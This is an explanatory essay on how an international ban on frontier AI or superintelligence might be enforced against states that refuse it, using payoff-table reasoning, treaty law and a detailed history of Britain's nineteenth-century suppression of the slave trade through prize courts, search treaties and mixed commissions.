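# Enforcing an international ban on dangerous AI development against states that refuse it, and the record of slave trade suppression

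## What an AI ban would prohibit and why states outside it matter

A ban on frontier AI development is a proposed prohibition, in national law or in a treaty, on building AI systems beyond some level of capability. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The proposals usually aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a ban expect that nobody could control such a system, and that losing control of it could be fatal to humanity. No such treaty is in force. If one came into force, some states would refuse to sign and others might sign and cheat, which is an old problem in international law.

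Developers train a frontier model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through computers, which adjust the model's billions of internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve. The computation this takes is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. By 2025, the largest training runs had passed 10^26 FLOP. A high-end AI chip sold in 2023 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so one chip would need nearly 8,000 years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. Thirty thousand of them, with fast links between them, would need about three months and tens of megawatts of power.

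Many proposals would limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, because a building full of AI chips is hard to hide and very few companies can make them. But compute is an imperfect measure of danger. As methods improve, developers can get the same capability from fewer operations, so any fixed limit on compute will permit more capable AI over time.

### What the proposals would stop

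The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, have called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres, quotes their demand. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules. The act would also direct the government to seek agreements to prevent anyone in the world from building superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a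 bill the same month against the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

What counts as superintelligence is less clear than the titles suggest. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition is much broader than "far exceeds the best humans". The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that these include the capacity to deceive humans or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that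 they also include the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors' own press release attributes to today's models. On that reading, the bill outlaws systems the leading laboratories already have. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

The objection matters even more abroad than at home. A foreign inspector can count chips and read power meters, but a model's owner can dispute for months whether the model can deceive. A draft treaty of November 2025 partly avoids this problem by capping the FLOP used in training runs and tracking chips.

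### Where the politics stands in late 2026

The widest call for limits so far stops well short of a ban. On 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly opened, twenty-two leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. No American or Chinese leader did. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

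During the rest of that week, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Roll Call quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) asked for an outright prohibition. In London, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill and to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan reports that the government said it did not support the bill.

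Washington and Beijing, meanwhile, held their first AI dialogue in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, amid what Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) calls fresh friction over American chip restrictions. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but neither government has published terms for them. At the same talks Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott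 Bessent, said the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The White House said after the September summit that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. So when either leader talks about superintelligence, he may mean AI in general rather than the technology that campaigners want to ban.

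### The free-rider problem in numbers

A free rider is a state that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Suppose two states, A and B, can each either restrain their AI development or build. The table below uses invented numbers. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

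Both states do better under mutual restraint (3 each) than in a race (2 each). But whatever B does, A gets more by building than by restraining (4 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 2 instead of 0 if B builds). B faces the same choice, so the race is the only stable outcome in this table, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

The two states can still hold back if they face this choice repeatedly and each will build in every later round once the other has built. A state that cheats then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so restraint holds as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Arms control often depends on this kind of patience. It is harder to sustain with AI because many people believe that the first state to get far enough ahead will stay ahead, so there may be no later round. An essay in Lawfare describes racers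 who think the winner will "rule the world", and warns that second place could mean annihilation if war came.

Inspection and penalties change the payoffs more directly. They reduce the payoff from building by the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss that follows. If inspectors have an even chance of catching a builder and the penalty is 1.5, building against a restrained rival yields 4 minus 0.75, or 3.25, which is still more than the 3 from restraint. If the penalty doubles to 3, building yields 2.5, so restraint is better. If the penalty stays at 3 but the chance of detection falls to one in five, building yields 3.4 and is again the better choice.

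To deter a state from building, the expected penalty has to exceed 1 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival builds. If the penalty is between 1 and 2, mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If falling behind is as bad as feared in the Lawfare essay, so that a state that restrains itself alone gets −10 instead of 0, the penalty needed when the rival builds rises from 2 to 12. The penalty needed to deter a state that trusts its rival stays at 1, but a state that doubts its rival becomes very hard to deter.

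Penalties also hurt the state that imposes them. If B builds while A restrains, A gets 0. Pressure that makes B stop at a loss of 1 to A leaves A with 2, so it is worth applying. If the loss is 4, A ends up with −1, which is worse than tolerating B, and B can guess this. In a coalition of many states, the free-rider problem also applies to enforcement, since each member would like another to do the punishing.

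All of this assumes that B can build dangerous AI. *America First*, a newsletter essay, disputes that for the present, arguing that if only the United States can produce a frontier model, it could slow down without waiting for China. That would remove the problem only while the American lead lasted, and a long enough pause would end that lead.

### When winning is also losing

Much of the case for a ban assumes a different payoff table. Suppose both states believe that if either builds, there is a one-in-five chance that both will be destroyed, and each values destruction at −10. A state that builds alone then expects four-fifths of 4 minus one-fifth of 10, or 1.2. The other cells change in the same way.

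| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −2, 1.2 |
| A builds | 1.2, −2 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Nobody now wants to break a working agreement, even without inspectors or penalties, because keeping it is worth 3 and breaking it is worth 1.2. With these numbers, a chance of destruction above about 7 per cent is enough to remove the incentive to break it. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a forum essay, expresses roughly this hope. It includes a scenario in which the US government "wakes up" to the danger and ambitious proposals such as a treaty with China become thinkable.

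Fear alone does not prevent a race, though. The race is still stable in the second table, because once B is building, A risks destruction anyway and can at least share in the gains by building too (−0.4 beats −2). The fear also has to be mutual. If B thinks the danger is nonsense, the first table still describes B's payoffs, so B builds whatever A does, and A does better by building too, despite its fear. Once B is building, A has reason to hold back only if a second racer makes disaster much more likely, here by raising the chance from one in five to more than one in three. So the state that most needs deterring is the one that does not share the fear, and it is also the least likely to join a treaty based on that fear.

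### What a treaty can and cannot reach

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. A treaty's rules can still bind other states if they become customary international law, but that usually takes years of consistent practice, and a state that objects throughout can remain exempt. The UN Security Council can impose duties on all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision.

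If a party to the ban trains a prohibited model, it breaches the treaty, and the other parties may respond to the breach. A state that never joined does not breach the treaty by training the same model, so other states need some other legal ground to seize its property or attack its data centres. They may still refuse to trade with it, generally without needing its permission.

Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, and enforcement is what happens to a state that is not. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working on site at laboratories and data centres, questioning employees and examining hardware by hand, and is optimistic that they could make a secret training run extremely difficult. That may be right where a government lets the inspectors in. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*,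 asks states to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, which also assumes that both governments agree to one. The institution in the Finnish-published call could verify and convene, but the text gives it no power to punish. Aguirre does name a penalty that a state can impose by itself, which is to exclude unsafe companies from its market.

### Why the slave trade

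Britain outlawed the slave trade for its own subjects in 1807 and then spent sixty years trying to stop everyone else. The business was profitable and mobile, and other governments protected it, so British officials had to deal with most of the problems that a coalition against frontier AI would face: foreign ships they had no right to search, treaty partners who signed but did not enforce, and traders who changed flags. The comparison covers only methods of enforcement. The slave trade forced millions of Africans into captivity and killed a great many of them, and nothing in AI development is morally equivalent. The evidence of harm also differs, because people could see the trade's victims, whereas the catastrophe that a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent is a forecast.

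Four questions make the cases comparable. The first is who may inspect, which sets the chance of detection in the payoff table. For a state outside the treaty, possibly no one may. The second is who decides that a captured ship was a slaver, or that a cluster of chips was training a forbidden model. A penalty that depends on a friendly court is weaker than its stated terms suggest. The third is where the activity moves when one route closes, because a penalty in one port or country deters little if the next one is open. The fourth is who bears the losses in money, lives or trade, and how long voters will accept them.

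## Britain seizes foreign slave ships without consent, 1807 to 1817

Britain dominated the slave trade when Parliament banned it. British ships had carried 52 per cent of the captives transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, according to Martinez's *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (2008). The Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade became law on 25 March 1807. From 1 May it forbade British subjects, and anyone living in British territory, to deal in slaves or carry them from Africa, and fined offenders £100 for each captive. Under the text reproduced in *Legislation on the slave trade*, anyone who fitted out a ship for slaving forfeited it, and anyone who insured a slaving voyage owed £100 plus three times the premium.

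Historians have long argued about why Parliament gave up such a profitable business. Eric Williams held in 1944 that the West Indian plantations were already declining and that industrial capitalists stood to gain from abolition. Martinez sides with later historians, who found that abolition caused the decline and who give more weight to religious revival, Enlightenment ideas and a large popular movement. The moral campaign was real, but the war with France also helped, and Britain seemed to have unusually little to lose by acting alone. In 1806 the abolitionists won a law against supplying slaves to the colonies of France and its allies, which they presented as a war measure. French power in the West Indies had shrunk by then, and Haiti, once France's most productive sugar colony, was independent, so British planters had less competition to fear. Helfman (2006), in *The Court of Vice Admiralty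 at Sierra Leone*, adds a naval motive, since a ban would free the ships of Bristol and Liverpool for the fight against Napoleon.

After the 1807 Act, Britain had a free-rider problem, because abolishing its own slave trade would cost it more if other countries continued theirs. Foreign ships could take over the voyages that British ships gave up, and rival colonies would keep receiving new labourers while British colonies received none. The British West Indian planters had been the strongest opponents of the Act, but because of this competition they soon wanted the navy to stop other countries' trade too.

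Britain's rivals had little wish to suppress the slave trade. The United States banned it from 1808 but spent little on policing ships under its own flag. Portugal's foreign minister told Britain in 1807 that even discouraging the trade was "utterly impracticable", and Spain left its traders alone.

### A right of search borrowed from the war

Britain had no treaty that let it stop foreign slave ships, but it was at war. Under the law of nations, as international law was then known, a state at war could stop neutral merchant ships to check whether they were really enemy ships, were carrying contraband or were running a blockade. The captor took a suspect ship to a prize court, which decided whether the captor could keep it as lawful prize. Britain's prize courts in the colonies were the vice admiralty courts. After 1807, naval captains began to bring foreign slavers to these courts for condemnation,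 a ruling that a ship is forfeit.

The 1807 Act gave naval captains a financial reason to seize foreign slave ships. It allowed a bounty of up to £40 for each man, £30 for each woman and £10 for each child found on a ship taken as prize of war. Those rates were twice what a naval officer earned for captives seized under the ban on British slave trading. According to Helfman, the Treasury had paid naval captains £191,100 in slave bounties by mid-1815.

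In the leading case, a British warship captured the American ship *Amedie* in 1808 as it carried 105 captives from Africa to Cuba. Britain was at war and the United States was neutral, so Britain had at least an arguable right to search the ship. The vice admiralty court at Tortola condemned the ship, and Sir William Grant gave judgment on the appeal in the prize appeal court in London in 1810.

Grant conceded that Britain could not legislate for other countries, and that no treaty or custom banned the trade for everyone. But Parliament had declared the trade contrary to justice and humanity, so he held that a British court could presume it unlawful unless some law permitted it. That put "the whole burden of proof" on the owner to show that his own country's law allowed the voyage. American law did not, so the owner had no right of property in the captives for a court to restore. The captives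 went free and the captor got the ship.

This let a British court claim to be respecting American law, although the United States had never asked for its help. It also meant that a state that had banned the trade on paper could lose its ships to the British navy, while a state that had kept the trade legal could get them back. The court in Sierra Leone condemned the *Diana*, a Swedish slaver, on the ground that no country legally authorised the trade any longer. On appeal, Sir William Scott, judge of the High Court of Admiralty, found that Swedish law still allowed it and gave back the ship and its cargo. Chief Justice John Marshall later explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Antelope* (1825) that the legality of a capture depended on the law of the ship's own country.

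### Robert Thorpe's court at Freetown

Robert Thorpe, the judge closest to the African trade, took a much wider view. A committed abolitionist, he became chief judge at Freetown in Sierra Leone in 1808, although he admitted that he had studied the relevant law "merely as a Gentleman at College". When he asked London for instructions in 1812, Scott replied that he should obey Acts of Parliament, respect treaties and learn from having his mistakes corrected on appeal. Thorpe concluded that the 1807 Act had declared the trade unlawful under the law of nations, so any foreign slave ship could lawfully be seized unless a treaty with Britain protected it. Only Portugal had such a treaty, signed in 1810, and it covered only the trade from Portugal's own African territory. Grant had let owners rely on their own country's law, but Thorpe in effect required Britain's written consent. He claimed jurisdiction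 over about 2,500 kilometres of coast.

Even so, most slavers got through. By Martinez's figures, vice admiralty courts tried between 9 and 20 per cent of the known slaving voyages that set out in each year from 1808 to 1815. An owner who loses one ship in five still breaks even if each loss costs him four times the profit from a successful voyage.

British officials also abused the system. William Maxwell, governor of Sierra Leone, sent armed expeditions against slave traders' posts on land, and one came back with three prisoners, three Spanish ships and goods worth more than £10,000. Thorpe was away in London, so Maxwell's friend the colonial surgeon sat as chief judge and sentenced the three to transportation. The prisoners had reached Portsmouth, on their way to the penal colony at Botany Bay, when the Privy Council released them.

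Much of this evidence comes from a petition by William Page, the London agent of Havana's slave merchants, who had good reason to exaggerate. Helfman also relies on the petition for the statement that the court at Freetown condemned more than two hundred Spanish ships. Martinez's figures show only 150 vice admiralty cases, across all flags and courts, among voyages that began between 1806 and 1815. Page may have counted coastal vessels as well, but his number looks high.

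His complaint about appeals is harder to dismiss. Owners had twelve months and a day to appeal. The *Juan* left Havana in January 1813, but its owner did not learn of its capture until November, and the British held its master for almost a year.

The people the navy took off these ships were not always free afterwards. The 1807 Act let officials enlist them in the army or navy, or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years. Farmers and merchants at Freetown took many of them as apprentices, a practice Thorpe later called a "new slavery".

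### Le Louis and the return of peace

The wartime right of search ended with the war. On 31 October 1815 the admiralty lawyer Christopher Robinson advised the foreign secretary that no English court had approved the seizure of genuinely Spanish slavers. In July 1816 the government acknowledged that peacetime searches were illegal. But captures had continued after the peace. Vice admiralty courts tried thirty ships that set out in 1816, more than for any other year of the period.

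*Le Louis*, a French ship, left Martinique on 30 January 1816. On 11 March the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* caught it off Cape Mesurado, in what is now Liberia. According to the law report of the High Court of Admiralty case *Le Louis* (1817), the French crew had bargained for twelve captives but had not yet taken them on board. The crew fought back, killing eight of the British crew and wounding twelve. Three Frenchmen also died, according to the research project Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies. The court at Sierra Leone condemned the ship for slaving and resisting the search, and the owners appealed to Scott.

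The Crown's lawyers relied on *The Amedie*. They said France had promised in the peace treaty of November 1815 to end the trade, so the court should presume that it had done so unless the owners proved otherwise. They also argued that men with blood on their hands could not ask a court for their property back.

Scott ruled against them on 15 December 1817. He started with the search, which the Crown had hoped to treat as secondary. He held that all states had an equal right to use the high seas, so none could stop another's ships in peacetime unless they were pirates or a treaty allowed it. Slavers were not pirates in the legal sense, because pirates attack the ships of every country. He also could not call the trade contrary to the law of nations, however detestable it was, because that law rested on what states had long done and agreed, and states had long allowed the trade. France had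 specifically refused to give Britain a right of search. In Marshall's summary, Scott found no proof that French law had yet banned the trade, while Martinez reads him as accepting that it had. The search was unlawful in either case. Scott warned his government against "a moral crusade of converting other nations by acts of unlawful force".

He also said that if a captain brought in a French ship full of captives, the court should give the ship back and "leave the foreigner to the justice of his own country". *Le Louis* itself had no captives aboard. The eight deaths made no difference, since the Crown could not confiscate a ship for resisting a search the navy had no right to make. Owners of other foreign slavers that the navy had taken since the peace without treaty permission could now expect to win on appeal if they were still in time.

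Wartime condemnations had a stronger legal basis. In 1825 Francis Scott Key told the U.S. Supreme Court that the two rulings could be reconciled because the *Amedie* had come lawfully before the court as a wartime capture and *Le Louis* had not. He was arguing for the freedom of Africans found on the *Antelope*, a Spanish slave ship. A privateer with a largely American crew had seized the ship, and an American revenue cutter had then brought it into Savannah.

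Marshall agreed that the trade violated natural law. But he wrote that no nation could make rules for another, so the trade "remains lawful to those whose governments have not forbidden it". Even if a government had forbidden it, foreign warships could not seize that country's slavers in peacetime, because no country's courts enforce the criminal laws of another. A divided court let stand the return of captives to the Spanish claimants, but only the ninety-three they could prove had been on the ship.

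### Paying for consent

Britain had been trying to buy agreement since the summer of 1814. The first peace treaty with France let the French trade in slaves for another five years, and more than 750,000 of Britain's about 12 million people signed petitions against it. Viscount Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, privately thought that "morals were never well taught by the sword", but he could not ignore the petitions. He offered France money or a West Indian island, and France refused both. Spain turned down a loan of 10 million Spanish dollars, which it badly needed, because its ministers thought their colonies could not survive without the trade.

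The European powers met at the Congress of Vienna to settle the peace, and on 8 February 1815 they issued a joint declaration condemning the slave trade as repugnant to humanity and universal morality. They said they could not "prejudge the period that each particular Power may consider as most advisable" for abolition, and the declaration set no deadline and created no right of search, court or penalty. Russia, Austria and Prussia had readily supported Britain, but none of them had a significant maritime empire to lose. Martinez classes the declaration as soft law at best and "cheap talk" at worst. Klose (2021), in *From National Ban to International Implementation*, sees it as a turning point, because the powers had jointly condemned the trade for the first time and later negotiations built on that. The declaration may have made those negotiations easier, but it did not make the capture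 of *Le Louis* lawful.

Money worked better with Portugal, which depended on British military and financial support, and eventually with Spain. The Dutch needed no payment.

| State | What Britain gave | What the state agreed to ban |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1814 | Nothing | The whole trade |
| Portugal, January 1815 | £300,000, and forgiveness of what remained of a £600,000 loan | Its trade north of the equator |
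| Spain, September 1817 | £400,000 | Its trade north of the equator at once, and the rest from 30 May 1820 |

Portugal gave up the smaller part of its slave trade, since most of its captives went to Brazil, south of the equator. Britain had still not paid the £300,000 by July 1817, when a new treaty promised it in two instalments with interest.

Officially, Portugal's money was compensation for ships that British courts had wrongly condemned, and Spain's was partly for the same thing. Together the two countries received £700,000 in cash, more than three and a half times what the Treasury had paid naval captains in bounties up to 1815, so seizing ships without consent was expensive. Helfman argues that the seizures forced the slaving powers to negotiate. Spain still refused in 1814 after years of captures, which counts against that argument, although the captures did give both countries a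 grievance that Britain could settle as part of a bargain. Martinez thinks it unclear why the two countries agreed, but points to the money.

In return, the 1817 treaties with Spain and Portugal allowed each side's navy to search the other's merchant ships, which British warships could not do in peacetime without consent. Captured slavers went to courts with judges from both countries. But the payments were far less than either country would lose by ending its slave trade, so both had reason to take the money and enforce the ban half-heartedly. For years afterwards, British diplomats reminded both governments that they had been paid in advance.

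## Search treaties and the mixed courts

Britain signed search treaties with Portugal in July 1817, Spain that September and the Netherlands in May 1818. Each treaty established a mutual right of search and created two mixed courts with judges from both countries, one in a British possession and one in the partner's territory. Three of the courts sat in Freetown, and the others in Rio de Janeiro, Havana and Suriname. The courts began work in 1819.

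British officials in Sierra Leone had suggested something like this in April 1817, when they advised Castlereagh that other governments would object less to losing ships if their own courts, or a tribunal appointed for the purpose, made the ruling. Britain had already used joint commissions, such as the one it set up with the United States in 1794 to settle claims left over from the American Revolution. But those commissions, as Martinez points out, dealt with losses that had already happened. The mixed courts would be the first international courts to judge captures made after they were set up.

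At the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, Russia proposed going further, with a permanent institution drawn from all "civilized States" that would have a governing council, a judicial system and a navy that could search ships of every flag. British ministers doubted that such a complicated system could be kept running, and they had already failed to persuade France to accept a mixed court. Britain continued to sign treaties one at a time. This left out ships from countries that had not signed one, and the terms for Spanish and Portuguese ships differed in ways that mattered a great deal in court.

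### One ship, from boarding to auction

The Spanish treaty governed almost everything a British captain could do if his patrolling warship met a Spanish schooner off West Africa in 1821. Hansard prints it in full as *Treaty between his Britannic Majesty and his Catholic Majesty*. The captain had to carry special instructions in English and Spanish. Only an officer of at least lieutenant's rank could conduct the search, and he had to do it "in the most mild manner". The captain could detain the schooner only if captives were found on board for sale, and African sailors and servants did not count as captives.

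If there were captives, the captain wrote a declaration describing the state of the ship when he found it. He also gave the schooner's master a signed certificate listing the papers he had seized and the number of captives on board. The master and at least part of his crew had to stay on the ship, as did the captives, unless illness or the length of the voyage made it urgent to land them. The treaty's stated reason for keeping them aboard was that the owner's loss would be easier to repair if the court ruled for him. Until the judges decided, the treaty treated the captives as cargo that might have to be returned.

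After a capture, a junior officer and a small prize crew sailed the slave ship to the nearest court. Some captives almost always died on the way or while waiting for a ruling. In the second half of 1838, between two and thirty-one captives died on each of the ten ships brought before the Anglo-Portuguese court at Freetown. Freetown's governor often let the survivors ashore during the case. The authorities in Havana and Rio generally refused, because they thought freed Africans would unsettle the enslaved population. People on shore there also made armed attempts to retake captives and free the ships' crews, according to Bethell (1966), in *The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*. The Admiralty eventually moored an old warship in each harbour as a hospital and prison.

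In court, the captor handed over the ship's papers and a sworn account of the capture. The registrar, whom the host government appointed, asked witnesses from both ships a standard list of written questions. These covered who owned the schooner, where it had been on this voyage and whether anyone had destroyed any of its papers. He wrote down a summary of the answers and passed the file to the two judges, who had usually not seen the witnesses. Representatives called proctors, who were not always lawyers, then argued the case for each side.

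The judges were supposed to rule within twenty days of the ship's arrival. Missing witnesses could extend this to two months, and a party who paid for the delay could get up to four months more. In practice cases took from a few days to several months, and Freetown was usually the quickest court. On 9 June 1840 Joseph Denman, commanding HMS *Wanderer*, detained a Spanish schooner. It reached Freetown on 14 June and the court condemned it ten days later, according to Her Majesty's Commissioners' *Mixed Court report on seized 'Maria Rosaria'*.

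If the two judges disagreed, they drew lots between two arbitrators, one from each country. The one chosen joined them, and the majority decided. Decisions could not be appealed unless a commissioner had died and the rest had carried on without him. In that case, according to Hansard, the losing party could appeal to the sister court across the Atlantic. But a Spanish owner lost that right at Freetown if Spain left its seat empty for twelve months, which gave Spain a reason to send a replacement.

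Seizing the wrong ship could ruin a captain financially. If the court released it, he owed the owner damages, and his government had to pay if he could not. For a total loss, the damages listed in the treaty included the value of the ship, its freight and the price its captives would have fetched at their destination, less an allowance for the usual deaths on the crossing. If the ship was only delayed, the owner was due £5 to £15 a day, depending on its size, for vessels of up to 300 tons. Unpaid sums carried interest at 5 per cent.

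If the court condemned the schooner, the vessel went to public auction and the two governments divided the proceeds. Part of the money covered the court's expenses, and much of the rest usually went to the captors as prize money. The commander of one fast and successful ship received £2,628 between 1839 and 1843.

Another weakness of the auctions was that slave traders could bid. Her Majesty's Commissioners' *Mixed Court report on seized 'Republicano'* describes how Nathaniel Hoyt, until recently master of the condemned slaver *Octavia*, bought the condemned brig *Republicano* for £160 in 1840. The navy bought some of the best ships itself. Its most successful cruiser off West Africa around 1830, the *Black Joke*, had been a Brazilian slaver. Spain agreed in 1835 that the courts could break up condemned ships and sell the pieces, and part of the Freetown shore became known as Destruction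 Bay. Brazil refused, and Portugal did not agree until 1842.

The captives received certificates of freedom. Clerks entered each person's name, age, language and identifying marks in a register, which gave some protection against re-enslavement, according to SlaveVoyages, a database of slaving voyages. Under the treaty, the freed captives were then handed to the government of the territory where the court sat, "to be employed as servants or free labourers".

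### What the courts achieved

The mixed courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. They did most of this work at Freetown, close to where the navy made most of its captures. The Foreign Office's historians note in *Slavery in Diplomacy* that the colony also had a friendly government and an existing settlement of freed people. The figures below come from Martinez's count of voyages in the slave trade database.

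| Court | Ships condemned | Ships released | Share condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone (Freetown) | 484 | 29 | 94% |
| Havana | 48 | 7 | 87% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Loanda (Angola) | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The courts that sat in a slaving power's own territory heard few cases, and those at Rio and Loanda were much more likely to release the ship. Bethell counted slightly different totals, 50 cases at Havana and 44 at Rio, but they show the same pattern. The courts freed about 65,000 people at Freetown, 10,000 at Havana and 3,000 at Rio.

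From 1830 to 1845, an average of 18.8 per cent of known slaving voyages ended up in a mixed court. The share peaked in 1835, at 39 per cent of the voyages that set out. Martinez warns that both figures are probably too high, because the database's compilers used court records as one of their sources. A ship that came before a court was almost certain to enter the database, while one that reached Cuba unnoticed might have left no record.

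The database covers more than 80 per cent of the transatlantic slaving voyages that historians think took place over four centuries. If it included every court case but only 80 per cent of voyages, the true average would be about 15 per cent, and the figure for 1835 about 31 per cent. The error is probably smaller than that because records are better for the later years. British vice admiralty courts also condemned slavers in this period, and the economic historian David Eltis estimated that all the courts together stopped about one ship in five.

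Capture was a serious business risk, but most slavers still got through. Bethell thought it remarkable that the navy caught as many as it did, since it never had more than eight ships on the whole West African coast before 1840, and many of them sailed poorly. Nelson (2015), in *Liberated Africans in the Atlantic World*, writes that scholars have generally treated the courts as a forerunner of effective suppression that did not deter traders. But the arrests did raise traders' costs. Witnesses told Parliament that insurance premiums rose at times and that some underwriters stopped covering ships seized under the treaties.

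The number of courts mattered much less than the number of cruisers and the terms of the treaties. Several South American republics agreed to join the system around 1840, but the Argentine, Chilean, Bolivian, Uruguayan and Dutch courts had no cases in 1844, according to Her Majesty's Commissioners' *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1844*. The remaining Freetown courts judged 27 ships that year, down from 61 in 1839, because Britain had begun sending more of the ships it captured to its own courts.

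### How independent were the judges?

Few of the British judges had any legal training. Many died of tropical disease in the post, which at first paid well. The senior British judge at Freetown earned £3,000 a year when the colony's governor earned £2,000. The Foreign Office told the judges to combine zeal against the trade with "the strictest justice towards the parties concerned". It also sent them legal opinions, told them when it thought they had decided a case wrongly, and once reprimanded them for not using black ink. The foreign judges also took instructions from their governments.

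The best test of the mixed courts' independence comes from the Anglo-Brazilian court at Freetown. Brazil had taken Portugal's place in the system after becoming independent. The court heard 109 cases, but a Brazilian judge took part in only 28. The two judges agreed in 18 of these and split in the other ten, with the British judge voting to condemn the ship and the Brazilian to release it. In all ten, the arbitrator, chosen by lot, sided with the judge from his own country.

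If each arbitrator had been equally likely to support either judge, regardless of nationality, that would have happened about one time in a thousand. So in contested cases the lottery effectively decided the verdict. There were exceptions elsewhere. In an 1840 case at Rio, for example, the British arbitrator supported the Brazilian judge. But the last two cases in any mixed court followed the usual pattern. In 1864 a British arbitrator's vote condemned a Spanish ship at Freetown, and in 1866 a Portuguese arbitration released a Portuguese ship at Loanda.

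Even so, the lottery was well designed. If Brazil's judge and arbitrator had voted to release every ship and Britain's had voted to condemn every ship, the court would still have condemned about half of them. A partner acting in bad faith could halve the expected penalty for slaving but not eliminate it. Without a tie-breaker, one hostile judge could have blocked every condemnation. If Britain had always chosen the tie-breaker, it would have controlled the court, and no slaving power would have agreed to that.

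Vacancies upset this balance. Britain quickly replaced officials who died or fell ill at Freetown, but other governments often took years. After some early arguments, the parties agreed that the officials present should proceed, so British judges decided the other 81 Anglo-Brazilian cases alone, and Brazil gave up its half chance in each. Brazil may have been careless, or it may have cared more about its own coast, where its officials had far more influence over the trade.

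Many of the foreign judges seem to have been honest, and their British colleagues at Havana and Freetown sometimes praised them warmly. When Britain complained that a Brazilian judge at Freetown was mixing with slave traders, Brazil removed him. But some of the later Spanish judges at Havana owned large slave plantations, and the Portuguese judges at Loanda in 1844 and 1845 were notorious for taking part in the slave trade. One critic also complained that a British judge at Havana spent "his whole time" studying birds.

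### The *Maria da Gloria*

British judges sometimes ruled against the navy even when no foreign judge sat with them. In 1834, two of them returned a ship with several hundred captives aboard to its owner because they believed the treaty required it.

A British warship captured the *Maria da Gloria* off Brazil with more than 400 captives aboard and took it to the Anglo-Brazilian court at Rio. The court refused to hear the case because the ship had a Portuguese flag and papers and so was not Brazilian. The nearest court with jurisdiction over Portuguese ships was at Freetown, so Joseph Denman, then a young lieutenant, had to sail the captives back across the Atlantic. Seventy-eight of them died on the way, according to an essay in Boston Review. Bodleian Libraries' *Account of the capture of the slaver 'Donna Maria da Gloria'* records that the survivors spent two more months on board in Freetown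 harbour while the court considered their case.

Portugal had banned its slave trade only north of the equator, and the navy had caught the *Maria da Gloria* south of it. Portugal's seats on the court were empty, so the British commissioners William Smith and H. W. Macaulay decided the case alone and concluded that they had to give the ship back. "As men, our feelings have been greatly distressed," they wrote to the foreign secretary, Viscount Palmerston, after watching it leave. The captives crossed the Atlantic for a third time, towards slavery.

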